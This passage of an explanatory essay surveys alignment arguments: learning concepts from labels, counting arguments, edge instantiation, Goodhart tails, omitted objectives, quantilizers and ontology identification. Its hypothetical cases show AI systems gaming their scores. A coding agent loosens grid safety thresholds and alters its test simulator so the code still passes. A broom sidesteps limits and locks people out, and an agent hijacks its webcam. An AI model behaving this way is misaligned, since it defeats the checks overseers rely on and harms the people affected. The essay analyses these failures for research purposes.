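Yudkowsky applied this to Hibbard's plan with two imaginary datasets. The training set has three smiles, labelled positive, and eight other things, labelled negative: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The second set, which the AI encounters once it is a superintelligence, contains one new smile and two each of frowns, cats, galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. The programmers want the AI to accept only the new smile, but it might also accept the molecular smiley faces. The training labels don't rule this out, because they are consistent with all 2,048 ways of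 sorting the eleven items in the second set.

### Considerations that cast no shadow

In the mask example, better training data solved the problem. Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that some of the considerations people use to draw a boundary do not show up in any examples they could have supplied.

Yudkowsky imagined showing an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, breathing with a brain half turned to fluid. He wrote that such considerations "cast no shadow on the training data", because a person sorting the pictures would never have to decide whether breathing matters more than thought, and so the answer could not affect any label.

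Two labellers could disagree about what "alive" means and still give the same label to every picture from ancient Greece. One might believe that a person is alive as long as the body breathes, and the other that a person is alive only while some capacity for thought remains. The AI would receive the same data from either labeller and learn the same concept, which must classify Schiavo wrongly by one labeller's standard. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a faster computer. The argument doesn't depend on how many concepts there are or how a learner chooses among them.

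The argument assumes that the labels are the AI's only evidence. It also doesn't rule out that the AI's bias happens to favour the right labeller, though nothing in the pictures would cause this.

The claim is less secure for molecular smiles than for Schiavo. A labeller who rejects masks, dolls and emoticons is already applying the idea that a smile needs a person behind it, so the labels contain some evidence of that idea. Yudkowsky's training set had frowns and cats but no masks, which made it easy to learn the wrong concept from it. A designer can add masks because they already exist, but his wider point was that designers haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue through many of them before they knew their own answers.

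### Does the count predict anything?

The best-known attack on counting arguments addresses a different claim, made by some writers on AI risk, that training will probably give an AI harmful hidden goals because there are many more ways for it to have harmful ones than harmless ones. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. Far more possible networks memorise their training data and fail on new cases than succeed on both, yet trained networks usually do well on new cases.

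Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. Ruling out the assignments that conflict with 992 worked training problems shortens that number by little more than 4,000 digits. Networks trained this way do learn to add, although a network that picked at random from the remaining assignments would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right.

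Networks can do well on their training data and badly on everything else. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. These got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5%. The failed networks often had weights very similar to those of the successful ones, but ordinary training still didn't produce them.

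Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely unless there is some reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is one third if one picks the line's two ends at random, one half if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

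None of this refutes the count in *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky concluded that a learner's choice of concept depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, not on chance, and the network that learned addition is an excellent example of that. The criticism does limit what he can conclude from the count. The count shows that a learner's bias could differ from its teacher's, but only evidence about actual learners can show how often it does.

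Several people defended a more careful kind of counting in replies to Belrose and Pope. One argued that counting is equivalent to preferring simplicity, because a simple rule leaves more of a system's settings free. Suppose 20 binary switches control a program. A rule that fixes only 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 combinations produce it, while only 32 combinations produce a rule that fixes 15. Someone who counts combinations will expect the simple rule to be about a thousand times as likely, and will therefore expect networks to generalise. But the simplest rule may not be the one people want, as in the example of the smile-shaped objects.

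Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program learned to play a video game. In training, the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the problem went away. The program learned the intended rule even though countless others would still have fitted all of those games. This is encouraging when designers know what to vary, but it doesn't help with differences they haven't thought of.

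The 2026 post drew a similar exchange. One reader argued that almost any way of assigning probabilities to goals gives human-friendly ones a tiny share unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author replied that very few of the possible strands of DNA that would produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without great difficulty. The result depends on how the process selects. For concepts, at least, training does supply a lot of specific information about people, through their labels and writing.

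*Magical Categories* contains one prediction about inductive bias that has since been tested. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of building a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves, and said that people in the 1950s had believed AI might be that simple. In 2024 a reader commented that it had turned out to be roughly that simple. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network to evaluate positions, and language models trained on records of games have learned to play. Another reader added that a language model, when asked, distinguished molecular smiley faces from what people want.

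The chess example shows that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what networks can learn from examples. It is weaker evidence about values, because the rules of chess determine who has won in every final position, however strange. A programmer can therefore generate as many new games as she likes and label them all correctly, which nobody can do with examples of happiness.

### Text instead of photographs

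Hibbard had suggested in 2012 that better examples might come from what people actually do and say. He thought a machine should learn values this way because people follow them without being able to state them, and he saw a similar problem in language. Linguists spent generations writing down the rules of language, he told Muehlhauser, but programs built on those rules worked poorly. Programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real writing and speech did better.

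Text considerably weakens the claim about shadows. A label on a photograph records a verdict but not the reasons for it. The two people who sorted the ancient Greeks identically would write very different essays about what death is, and a program that read the essays could tell the two people apart. Writers also discuss cases that have never happened. Even ancient Greek text would be more useful than pictures of ancient Greeks. Plato's characters define death as the separation of the soul from the body, and a reader could try to apply that definition to a body that still breathes after the mind has gone.

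Considerations that nobody has put into words still leave no trace, in text or anywhere else. Experiments are needed to find out how well a language model can extend the reasons it has read to a truly new case. Text also raises the problem of whose views to follow. In Hibbard's plan, the designers would have chosen the teachers who labelled the photographs, but a large collection of text holds the views of both imaginary labellers and of many people who disagree with both. A program that learns from it may be able to predict what either labeller would decide about Schiavo, but the text alone won't settle which of them it should follow.

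## Edge instantiation: why the best-scoring outcome tends to be an odd one

A concept that misclassifies a few strange cases may do no harm as long as those cases never come up. But a maximiser picks whatever scores highest, so if the strange cases score highest, it will create them. The argument about edge instantiation is that strange cases usually do score highest.

The name comes from Arbital. According to its article *Edge instantiation*, most utility functions that people might write or teach have their maximum at an extreme edge of the range of possible solutions. Arbital classes edge instantiation as a kind of unforeseen maximum, which is itself a kind of Bostrom's perverse instantiation.

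Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how a programmer can go wrong by considering too few options. The best-scoring option she can think of is also a good one, so she concludes that an AI that maximises that score would be beneficial. But the AI searches a larger set of options and finds one that scores higher and is much worse.

Arbital's example is a proposal that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made at a conference in 2009. He wanted an AI to maximize its gains in compressing its sensory data, which it would achieve by finding patterns in the data. He expected this goal to produce science and art. Yudkowsky suggested in the question period that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. Each key would turn what looked like noise into a trivial pattern, which would yield a far larger gain than any discovery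 in physics. Arbital suggests that people overlook such options because, when they look for ways to meet a goal, they look for ones they would also like.

An unforeseen maximum could be an ordinary outcome that the programmer forgot. Edge instantiation is the further claim that the maximum will tend to be extreme.

### How counting smiles shrinks them

Suppose an AI has a tonne of matter and gets one point for each smiling face it makes. If a model face 10 centimetres wide weighs a kilogram, it can make 1,000 of them. A face one tenth as wide needs a thousandth of the matter, so at 1 centimetre the AI can make a million, and at 1 millimetre a billion. At 10 nanometres, about the size of a large molecule, it can make 10^24. Size isn't part of the score, but the AI scores highest by making the faces as small as it can, because smaller faces leave matter for more of them.

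This is why Arbital says that the problem is more than ambiguity. An AI that picked the size of a smile at random might pick an ordinary one, but a maximiser will choose an extreme one. Rewriting the score can simply move the result to the opposite extreme. If the AI got points for the width of its widest smile, it would put the whole tonne into one enormous face.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made the general point in a 2014 comment, *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimises over several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the solution. Russell compared this to King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

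The word "often" matters because a maximiser pushes an unmentioned variable to an extreme only if that helps the score. For example, the molecular faces could be any colour, unless paint uses up matter that could make more faces, in which case they will be bare.

*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, connects Russell's remark to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. The theorem applies when each unit of a given thing always adds the same number of points to the score and the limits form straight lines on a graph. If there is a best score, some corner of the permitted region achieves it.

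For example, a city might have 100 million pounds to divide between roads and parks, and score 3 points per million spent on roads and 2 per million spent on parks. An even split scores 250, while spending everything on roads scores 300. If the council then requires at least 20 million for parks, the highest-scoring plan spends exactly 20 million on parks, which is a corner of the new region of allowed plans.

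Diminishing returns can change this. If each new road is worth less than the last, the best plan may be a mixture. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that many real problems are close enough to linear for the result to hold approximately, but they don't estimate how many. Diminishing returns don't help anything the score omits. If parks earn no points, they will get no money as long as another road would still add points.

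### The cauldron and its patches

The usual illustration is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, as told in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. If the broom's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Arbital and two talks by MIRI researchers describe several attempts to repair the goal.

Mickey might forbid the broom to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The broom then stays under the limit itself but builds other machines that flood the workshop. The rule blocked one way of getting more water, but more water still raised the score, so the broom found the nearest way that the rule didn't cover.

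Mickey might instead reward the broom with 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so that extra water earns nothing. Yudkowsky discussed this version in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. But the broom maximises its expected score, and it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. Soares (2017) explained in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that there might be a leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim. In Arbital's example, if four buckets give a 99.9% chance of success and a flood gives 99.99%, the broom will choose the flood. Bostrom made the same point about an AI whose goal is to make only ten paperclips, which can always do more to make sure that there are ten.

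The yes-or-no goal also omits almost everything Mickey cares about besides filling the cauldron. Yudkowsky imagined that Mickey's utility function might give 1 point for a full cauldron, subtract 10 for a flooded workshop and at least 1,000 for a death, and add 0.2 if the result is funny. If we count only the points for the cauldron and the workshop, four buckets have an expected score of 0.999 and the flood has −9.0001.

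Mickey doesn't need to get the penalty for flooding exactly right. Flooding gains the broom only 0.0009 points, so any larger penalty will prevent it. But this penalty won't prevent the broom from gaining the last fraction of a percent in other ways that Mickey would also have to think of, such as locking everyone out of the workshop in case they drain the cauldron.

Another patch is to make the broom a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as any with an expected score of at least 0.999. Both the four-bucket plan and the flood would pass. Arbital points out that some other part of the broom's thinking may then decide between them. For instance, the process that suggests plans might favour those that take up the least disk space, which might include the flood. The broom might also build a helper that maximises, since that plan would pass too.

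This shows that a satisficer could flood the workshop, but not that it would. A broom that tried low-effort plans first would probably stop at four buckets. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader argued that people satisfice, as the economist Herbert Simon had observed, and that a sensibly designed machine would too. Another replied that nothing stops a programmer from giving a machine a single utility function to maximise. Both could be right, in which case the risk depends largely on which kind of machine people choose to build.

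### A flood that the broom understands

Edge instantiation can occur even when the AI has fully learned the human concept. The broom's world model might contain Mickey's concept of a full cauldron and correctly predict his horror at the flood. But his horror has no effect on the score, so the broom floods the workshop anyway.

Edge instantiation can also occur when the AI's objective relies on a faulty concept. Suppose engineers use a trained classifier as the objective, and it wrongly accepts one design in a billion. If they test it on a million random designs, they will probably never see a mistake. An AI that searches a trillion designs will come across about a thousand wrongly accepted ones, and if one of these scores higher than every genuine example, the AI will choose it. The partial-comprehension claim explains why the classifier makes such mistakes, and edge instantiation explains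 why the AI would select one.

Another reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that if an AI couldn't understand the second half of this instruction, there was no reason to think it could understand the first. That seems right, at least for an AI that takes instructions in English. But misunderstanding wasn't the broom's problem, and the designers would still have to make the AI rank plans by its understanding of the whole instruction.

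### True value plus error

Some imperfect scores hold up under heavy optimisation and others don't. One way to see the difference is to write a plan's score U as its true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

A plan can then score highly because it is good or because the error is large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that which of these is more likely depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

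An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0 as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Human height is light-tailed, and nobody is ten times as tall as average, whereas wealth is heavy-tailed, and many people are a thousand times as rich as average.

Suppose that outcomes become ten times rarer with each extra 10 points of true value. The table compares true value with a heavy-tailed error, whose chance of reaching x is 1 in x², and a light-tailed error, which becomes rare much faster as it grows. Both errors have the same chance of reaching 10.

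| Points | Chance that true value alone reaches this | Chance that a heavy-tailed error does | Chance that a light-tailed error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 million |
| 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 10^32 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^200 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a plan that scores 10 is probably good, but a plan that scores 100 almost certainly isn't, because an error of that size is a million times as likely as a true value of that size. If an AI accepts only plans that score at least 100, they will be about as good on average as plans chosen at random. With the light-tailed error, nearly all the plans that score 100 will have a true value not far below 100.

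Kwa and his colleagues proved general versions of both results. If error and true value are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans rises without limit.

The failure in the heavy-tailed case removes the benefit of optimising, but it is catastrophic only if an average plan would be. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of the universe's matter would be worthless, so he would expect a catastrophe from an AI that could choose among all such arrangements.

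Developers of language models often guard against bad scores by penalising the model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is small when two models give nearly the same probabilities to the same answers. Heavy-tailed errors can defeat this safeguard. Suppose a model's scores follow the heavy-tailed column of the table. The model can add at least 10 points to its average if about 1% of its answers score 1,000 or more. It can gain as much if one answer in 100,000 scores a million or more, and the penalty is then more than 500 times smaller because its behaviour has changed so little. With still rarer and higher-scoring answers, the model can keep the gain while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

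Kwa and his colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models. They collected scores for 30,000 random strings of text and for 16,000 strings written by a language model. Apart from one ambiguous result, the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors are probably light-tailed too.

Even light-tailed errors can keep the top scorers from having high true value if the errors depend on true value. For example, an exam might give very good and very bad students exactly the marks they deserve, but give middling students marks that are often much too high or too low. The errors cancel out at every level of ability, and huge errors are rare. But if the errors vary more widely than ability does, the highest marks will go to middling students. Kwa and his colleagues describe a mathematical version of this case, in which the average true value of the top scorers falls back to the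 overall average. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why researchers have found that answers get worse when training pushes too hard on a reward model.

If the partial-comprehension claim is right, a concept learned from examples will have errors of this kind, and the highest-scoring outcomes may be those where the concept is least accurate.

### What the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies scores that are correct about everything they include but leave something out. In its main example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to at most 100. The designers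 can't easily measure variety or well-being, so their score counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, the other two start at 7, and none of them can fall below 0. The score starts at 2 and true value at 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, true value rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The score is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. At that point the score and true value are both about 14, which leaves true value lower than where it started.

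The early rise makes such a system hard to test, because at first every improvement in the score is a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. If any variety were left, the system could trade some of it for more revenue. They also worked out when the harm has no limit, which is roughly when pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

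They found two remedies. If the system leaves every attribute omitted from the score exactly as it was, a gain in the score is a real gain, but this requires the system to protect things that nobody has listed. People can also secure steady improvement by revising the score repeatedly to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can respond. For this to work, the system must not interfere with the people who revise its score.

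In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe score would have to contain. They imagine a very capable coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could easily forbid this once they had thought of it, but Marklund and his colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to forbid in advance.

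They proved a lower limit on the information required, which grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome and with the number of safe outcomes the score has to identify. That number may be huge, because the agent won't be able to bring about most of them. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the score has to identify about a million safe outcomes before it is likely to include one the agent can achieve.

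But their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Real learners can often generalise much further. So the theorems, like Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts, don't settle how a learner will generalise, which depends on its inductive bias.

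### How wrong does a score have to be?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. For example, an AI with all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. Readers easily conclude from this that any error in a utility function will ruin everything once a powerful AI optimises it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In his version, a slightly wrong utility function may agree with the right one over a limited range of options. Extreme optimisation searches far outside that range, where the agreement breaks down, so the outcome it selects will be no better than a random one. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that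 Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference, since each completely removes something people value.

If the recommendation system's designers include variety and well-being but give them only half the weight they deserve, its recommendations have a true value of about 19 out of a possible 20, compared with 14 when those attributes are left out. This depends on the curved limit in the example, which means that pushing any one attribute very high requires giving up a lot of the others. If the system could always exchange one unit of variety for one unit of revenue, as in linear programming, half the proper weight would be no better than none. So a slightly wrong score may be nearly harmless or very harmful, depending on the kind of mistake and the trade-offs available.

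Carlsmith also objects that the argument applies to people as well as AIs. Some of his friends would happily accept a future of blissful experiences inside machines, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, most people would find one another's ideal futures worthless.

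A defender of the argument could accept this conclusion, or reply that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls that reply a strong hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Someone might also say that human desires tend to saturate, so that people stop caring much about getting more. Carlsmith asks whether designers could give an AI values that saturate too.

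He suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with unchecked power, since people have never needed exactly the same values to live together. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because AI might destroy the balance of power that has protected them. His criticism undermines the idea that a score must be perfect, but it doesn't answer the cauldron case, where the score omits something important and the broom is free to sacrifice it.

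### Optimising less

An AI might reduce this problem by not always choosing the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which takes a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 1%, no action can be more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original collection. So if a person would flood the workshop one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in 10,000.

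Unlike a satisficer's threshold, this rule limits how strongly the agent can favour an odd plan. But the quantilizer is very unlikely to find a brilliant plan that people would almost never try. This limit also weakens over a series of choices. If the agent picks from the top 1% twice, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. And if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, picking from a very small top fraction tends to select plans with large scoring errors, as in the table.

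Marklund and his colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, however little information a score contains about what people want, there is some score and some degree of optimisation that leave people better off than they were at the start. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It is encouraging about limited optimisation in general, but it doesn't establish where a designer should stop.

Another approach is to limit the AI's side effects. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky considered penalizing the AI for every difference between the world it produces and the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. An AI that cured cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patients died anyway, because their survival would count as a difference. The penalty might also fail to deter the AI from using up the atmosphere. Weather is chaotic, so almost any action will eventually change the position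 of every air molecule, and the AI would incur that part of the penalty whatever it did.

### AI systems that don't maximise anything explicit

A language model doesn't compare every possible answer and pick the one with the highest score, so edge instantiation may seem not to apply to it. Not all of MIRI's researchers expected an explicit maximiser either. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Soares predicted that the first artificial minds would be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

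The optimisation may happen during training instead. If a reward model gives odd answers the best scores, reinforcement learning can train a language model to produce them, even though the language model never searches for a maximum itself. How far the optimisation goes depends on how long the developers train the model and how strongly they keep it close to its original behaviour.

Training a model to imitate people optimizes much less for outcomes. Marklund and his colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that score the actions themselves, as imitation does. A broom that copied a careful servant would carry four buckets and stop. But imitation alone gives an AI little help with things nobody knows how to do, such as curing a cancer that is now incurable, so developers have a reason to reward results as well.

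Yudkowsky had a more general reason to expect advanced AI to behave like a maximiser. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose could spend a fortune on taxis going round in circles. He argued that an agent that avoids all such waste will behave as if it had a consistent utility function. This may be true, but it hardly restricts what that function is. A servant who carries four buckets and goes home also behaves as if he had a utility function, one that places a high value on going home. Consistency leads to a flooded workshop only if the utility function also keeps rewarding further effort and leaves out what the effort destroys.

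### When extreme cases become ordinary

Today's AI systems behave sensibly most of the time and strangely in unusual situations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that strange behaviour in extreme cases is evidence that an AI is pursuing something other than what its makers intended. They add that a superintelligence would face extreme cases constantly, because it would have options that no person or AI had ever had. They compare this to modern food, almost all of which would have been extreme by the standards of our distant ancestors, who had nothing like ice cream.

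Arbital had described the same process as a change of context. Yudkowsky had relied on it when he argued that Hibbard's machine might seem well taught until it could make molecular smiles.

This is a good argument against relying on how rare the failures are now, since the rate depends on which options an AI has. But it needs a further premise, because new cases are not always hard to classify. Ice cream was new, and people easily recognised it as food. A superintelligence could consider only unprecedented options and still classify nearly all of them as people would. The danger is greatest if its objective misclassifies some of them and gives those the highest scores.

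## Ontology identification: keeping a goal attached when the world model changes

The broom in the flooded workshop never loses track of the cauldron, because its world model always has a place for it. Ontology identification concerns an AI whose next world model may have no such place for the thing its goal refers to. (An ontology, in this sense, is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world.)

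### The diamond maximiser

This problem is hard to study with a goal like happiness. If the AI did something awful, nobody could tell whether it had lost track of happiness or had started with a bad description of it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* therefore imagines an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. This goal involves no difficult questions about human values, so if programmers still can't build the agent, the complexity of human values can't be the whole explanation.

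They might fail because they don't know what diamond ultimately consists of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, protons consist of quarks, and physicists may yet find something beneath quarks. Arbital calls this the problem of unknown substrate.

The programmers might also know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's world model, which looks to them like a mass of numbers. This is the problem of unknown representation. They could show the agent a diamond and a lump of graphite and note which numbers change, but they would have to start again if the agent later reorganised its model to save computing time. According to Arbital, reorganisations like this are likely to cause trouble long before any agent discovers new physics.

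### AIXI and the atomic universe

AIXI is a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings. Each program takes in AIXI's actions and predicts what AIXI will sense and how much reward it will get. AIXI favours short programs that have predicted well, and takes the action they predict will bring the most reward.

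To make AIXI pursue diamonds instead of reward, its designers would have to count the diamonds in the future that each program predicts. But they know only what a program's inputs and outputs mean, such as the pixels from a webcam. The program may contain a map of every atom in the room, but in a format that nobody chose and no general rule can decode. In Arbital's most extreme example, the program simulates a universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and that civilisation predicts what the webcam will show. To count the diamonds, the designers would have to decode the civilisation's thoughts.

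Designers could instead give AIXI the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds. AIXI could then build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

Arbital's next design, AIXI-atomic, avoids opaque programs by allowing only hypotheses that simulate a universe made of atoms, as physicists described them around 1900. Each simulation marks every carbon atom with the number 6 and lists the atoms bound to it, so the utility function only has to count the 6s bound to exactly four other 6s.

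When AIXI-atomic sees evidence of quantum physics, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows this. The simplest hypothesis left is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating a quantum universe and sending the results to the webcam. On this hypothesis, the diamonds that AIXI-atomic sees are only data in a simulation, and the only real ones are in the universe outside. AIXI-atomic will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond there. Arbital doesn't predict what AIXI-atomic would do, but the agent would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe.

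Allowing quantum hypotheses wouldn't help if the utility function were still defined in terms of 6s. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, where it finds no 6s and so scores every outcome zero. Filling a warehouse with diamond wouldn't raise its expected score. An action that would add 1,000 units of diamond to the universe outside the giant computer, if there is one, would raise the expected score by a millionth of 1,000, or 0.001. The agent would choose that action, despite being almost certain that no such universe exists.

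Designers today would include quantum physics, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so a design that relies on them could fail in the same way. A more practical agent would describe the world at several levels, using wings when it thinks about aeroplanes and atoms when it thinks about chemistry, so discovering quarks needn't change its concept of a wing. When Arbital published the article, nobody had a formal theory of how an agent should reason with such a model, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

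### Utility rebinding, carbon-14 and chimpanzees

A sensible agent that wanted diamonds and learned nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a utility function so that they refer to the corresponding things in a new world model. Arbital had no formula for doing this.

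One suggestion was to write a program that searches the model for anything that fits a description of diamond, and to run it again whenever the model changes. The description would have to mention carbon's six protons as well as the pattern of bonds, because silicon crystals have the same pattern. The designers would also have to know enough about the new model to recognise protons and bonds in it.

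Sometimes there is more than one reasonable way to rebind a term, and physics doesn't determine which one the agent should choose. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it will find that most carbon atoms have six of them but that carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. A jeweller who wants a stone to sell this year could ignore the difference, but someone who wants diamonds to last a million years could not.

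Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether we should care about it as we do about people. As long as we think of minds as indivisible, everything we meet may seem clearly a person or clearly not. Then we learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but not others, such as human language. If we redefine "person" in terms of these parts, our definition will determine how much chimpanzees matter, whether or not we meant it to.

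"Diamond" therefore becomes an unnatural category, one whose boundary depends on values, as soon as there is a borderline case in physics. The example was meant to avoid this difficulty. Arbital suggests avoiding it again by asking how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind. There would then be no borderline cases to decide, and the agent would only have to find diamond in its new model.

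People also have to rebind their values. Someone who learns that the world consists of atoms may feel that it can't contain love, or even people. Arbital suggests that this person can't find the things they value in the new description. Most people recover from this feeling, so they can evidently rebind at least some values, although nobody has written down how they do it.

A commenter on the article objected that the whole problem is "an artifact of the toy example" and that nobody would really define a goal by pointing to a list of atoms. The commenter argued that an AI would learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from experience, and could use the same method to work out what the word refers to under a new physical theory. Arbital had raised the concern that an AI that planned to ask its programmers might be unable to find them, because it defined them as made of carbon atoms and now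 saw only quantum fields. The commenter thought the AI's idea of a programmer would change along with its physics.

This is a good answer to the more dramatic failures. Language models can already explain carbon in terms of quantum theory without losing track of what a diamond is. But the commenter agreed that making an agent care about things in the world, and not just its own perceptions, is a real problem, and a concept learned from experience doesn't solve that by itself.

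### De Blanc's translation between models

In the paper that introduced ontological crises, de Blanc proposed a way to automatically translate a utility function from an old world model to a new one. His method applies to models with a finite number of states, where each action has some probability of leading to each state, and the agent has some probability of making each possible observation in that state.

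Call the old model O₀, the new one O₁ and the utility function U. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to the state of O₀ it most resembles, or to a mixture of several. The agent can then evaluate a new state by translating it into the old model and applying the old utility function:

U′(new state) = expected value of U(φ(new state))

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. If both maps are good, the agent can translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there and translate the prediction back. The result should nearly match the new model's direct prediction, and the same should hold starting from the old model. He measures the differences in both directions with KL divergence and adjusts the maps to minimize the total.

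De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five positions. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with its probabilities rounded. He used only the goal of reaching the right end, but the last column shows his map applied to a different goal.

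| New position | Matching old position | Score if the goal was the right-hand end | Score if the goal was the third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right-hand end, as de Blanc thought it should. But an agent whose goal was the third position would go to position 4. This raises a question like the one about carbon-14, even in a five-position corridor. Position 4 is correct if the programmer wanted the agent next to the right-hand end, but wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, so it sends the agent to position 4 in either case.

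De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It needs far too much computation for large models and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same, and his program sometimes settled on worse maps. It also requires both models as tables of probabilities, which nobody has for a neural network.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, adapted the problem to neural networks. They imagined an AI that operates a high-security vault containing a diamond. A network called the predictor takes in the current camera view and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI searches for plans that lead to videos people like.

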